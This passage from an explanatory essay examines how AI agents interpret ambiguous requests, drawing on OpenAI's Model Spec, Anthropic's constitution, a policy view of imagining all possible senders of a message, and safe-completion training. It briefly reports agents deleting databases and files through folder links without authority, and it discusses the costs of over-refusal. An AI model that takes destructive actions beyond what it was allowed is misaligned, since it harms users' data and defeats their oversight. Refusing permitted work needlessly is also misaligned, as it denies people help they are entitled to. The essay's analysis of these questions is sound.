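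Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian that would treat such cases differently. Before an agent uses a tool, a checkpoint tests for a gap in specification (what the user wants), verification (what the agent has confirmed) or authority (what the agent may do). The agent must then ask, check or hand the decision to someone else. Asking what the speaker meant would have helped little in any of these cases, because Lemkin's agent lacked authority and the other two needed to check the state of the disk.

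A question that stated the consequences could have helped. Anyone who wants the folder gone is likely to say yes to "Shall I delete the folder?", but "This will delete 48,000 files, including some stored elsewhere. Shall I go ahead?" lets the speaker notice a mistake about what is on the disk as well as a mistake about what the request meant. The agent can ask this only if it works out the consequences first. A recoverable copy protects against all these mistakes, and against disobedience, as long as the agent can't delete the copy too.

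Three accidents can't show how often agents misread requests. People are more likely to publicise the loss of a whole database than the mistaken removal of three files.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI published the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. The first of the document's five main values is being faithful to human intent, and the last is acting with care.

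In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one. By his account, under the new version the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and use other evidence about what the person wants. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The first two instructions are about interpreting the request, and the rest are about acting on it, by hedging or asking.

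OpenAI also distinguishes predicting a choice from making it. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it later. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Similarly, the speaker in the office hasn't approved deleting everything just because the helper thinks she probably would.

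In one respect, the new document separates interpretation from action less clearly than the old one. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI no longer distinguishes between pursuing the wrong goal and making a mistake in execution, and now puts both under failures that originate with the model. He would have kept the distinction, and the accidents with Gupta's files and the folder links are a good reason to keep it, because correcting a wrong goal requires finding out more about the speaker, while correcting a mistake in execution requires checking the disk.

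OpenAI also now lets users override the rule that models should control side effects and tell people about them. This may suit a user who wants a job done without interruptions, but anyone who gives up these warnings in advance also loses a chance to catch a misreading. Another rule is that models should treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. This is sensible because an agent that wrongly thinks it is in a test will treat deleting files as harmless.

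In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had already set out the aim for agents to fill in missing details themselves while keeping side effects under control. These goals can conflict. An agent that interprets "old" as "before this year" and starts deleting avoids asking a question but may destroy something the user needs.

Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This seems a fair worry about ambiguity in particular, because an agent can't satisfy both readings of a request when one requires a file to exist and the other requires it to be gone. The rules are also only aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

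### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to the goals and unstated standards behind them. If a business that uses Claude in its product gives ambiguous or conflicting instructions, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation. But if one instruction is more permissive and another more cautious, Claude should generally follow the cautious one.

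The last rule is about how to act, and it makes sense if being wrongly permissive tends to do more harm than being wrongly cautious. Like the office helper who deletes only the drafts, Claude can follow the cautious instruction without believing it's the one the business probably meant.

Anthropic also recognizes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so it asks Claude to look for ways to ask without stopping, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse, and keep working in the meantime. Claude should be especially careful with destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. This guidance is close to the concept of value of information. The helper can sort the drafts without asking anyone, but should ask just before it permanently deletes the signed reports.

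This rule still relies on the agent to recognise a destructive action. An agent that doesn't know it is deleting files through a folder link won't know to pause. Anthropic acknowledges in the introduction to the web version of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

### One reply for everyone who sends the message

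A language model often can't tell who is asking. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Claude's reply is then a policy for all of those people, and the probability it assigns to an intention is the share of them who have it.

Suppose 1,000 people send each of two messages. In each group, 990 are curious or careful and 10 want to hurt somebody. The first message is "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" and the second is "How much of each would fill a room with gas?" A full answer to either message gives each harmless sender 1 unit of benefit. A full answer to the first does 5 units of harm per harmful sender, because the warning is already on the bottle, and a full answer to the second does 1,000. General safety advice gives each harmless sender 0.6 units of benefit and does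 5 units of harm per harmful sender.

| Reply to all 1,000 people | Total for the first message | Total for the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 940 | −9,010 |
| General safety advice | 544 | 544 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The speaker probably means no harm in either message, with a credence of 0.99 for each, but the full answer is the best reply only to the first. For the second, the full answer would be better than general advice only if fewer than about one speaker in 2,500 meant harm.

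Anthropic draws a similar conclusion. It says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one person in a thousand, or in a million, could use its help to harm others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most people asking mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

Dividing each total by 1,000 gives the expected utility of replying to one unknown speaker, so thinking about a crowd doesn't change the arithmetic. It does make a small probability harder to dismiss. A helper with one colleague may reasonably doubt that an imagined one-in-a-thousand danger exists at all. But if a million people send a model the same message and one in a thousand means harm, the model will answer a thousand people who mean harm. Developers still need a basis for estimating that share, because a developer who invents it can justify refusing almost anything.

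The policy can also change who sends the message. If a model gives the full answer to anyone who claims to be a chemistry teacher, people who mean harm will make the same claim, and it will become weaker evidence that the speaker is a teacher. So the model can't treat the share of harmful speakers as fixed when it decides how much weight to give a stated reason.

Imagining the people who might send a message is less useful when the model has a lot of information about the speaker. The office helper is dealing with one colleague who has particular habits, and would be foolish to delete her files just because most people who use those words want everything deleted. The helper should imagine only people who would send this message in this situation, and that group shrinks as the helper learns more.

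### Judging the reply instead of the intention

OpenAI made a related change to its training in August 2025. The usual method had taught models to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on whether they judged it harmful. This works badly for dual-use requests, which ask for information that could serve a good or a bad purpose. The model has to judge the speaker's intention from a few words and then choose between two extreme responses.

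*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the replacement, which OpenAI calls safe-completion training. This training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can be within safety limits, and penalises an unsafe reply in proportion to how serious the harm would be. The model can earn the reward by doing what the speaker asked or, if that would be unsafe, by helping in another way. For example, it can explain a danger in general terms but leave out the details needed to cause it.

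Unlike zero-one loss, the proportional penalty gives a model that can't avoid every mistake a reason to avoid the worst ones first.

OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which it had trained this way, with the earlier model o3. Models trained with the method gave safer replies to dual-use prompts, had less severe failures, and were much more helpful. Human and automated evaluations both favored them. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in much more than its safety training.

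Some researchers want to keep more of the old approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model while it is running so that it still refuses the requests it would have refused before, but explains why and suggests something constructive. This matters most when a partial answer is itself dangerous. A firm refusal reveals nothing, whereas a model that looks for the most helpful safe reply has to judge correctly how much it can say. Several individually harmless replies may also add up to the instructions the model was meant to withhold. However, the paper also cites earlier findings that training centred on refusals can be shallow and brittle, so firm refusals may be less reliable than they seem.

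Partial answers also disadvantage harmless speakers. A chemist with a good reason to ask for exact quantities gets the same general advice as everyone else, when a model that correctly identified the intention would have answered in full. The policy is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the total loss to people like the chemist.

A model must also consider who will read a reply when judging it. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone in despair, so how harmful it is depends on who is likely to be asking and what they want. With safe-completion training, the model does not have to settle on one intention before it replies, but the range of possible intentions still determines which replies are safe.
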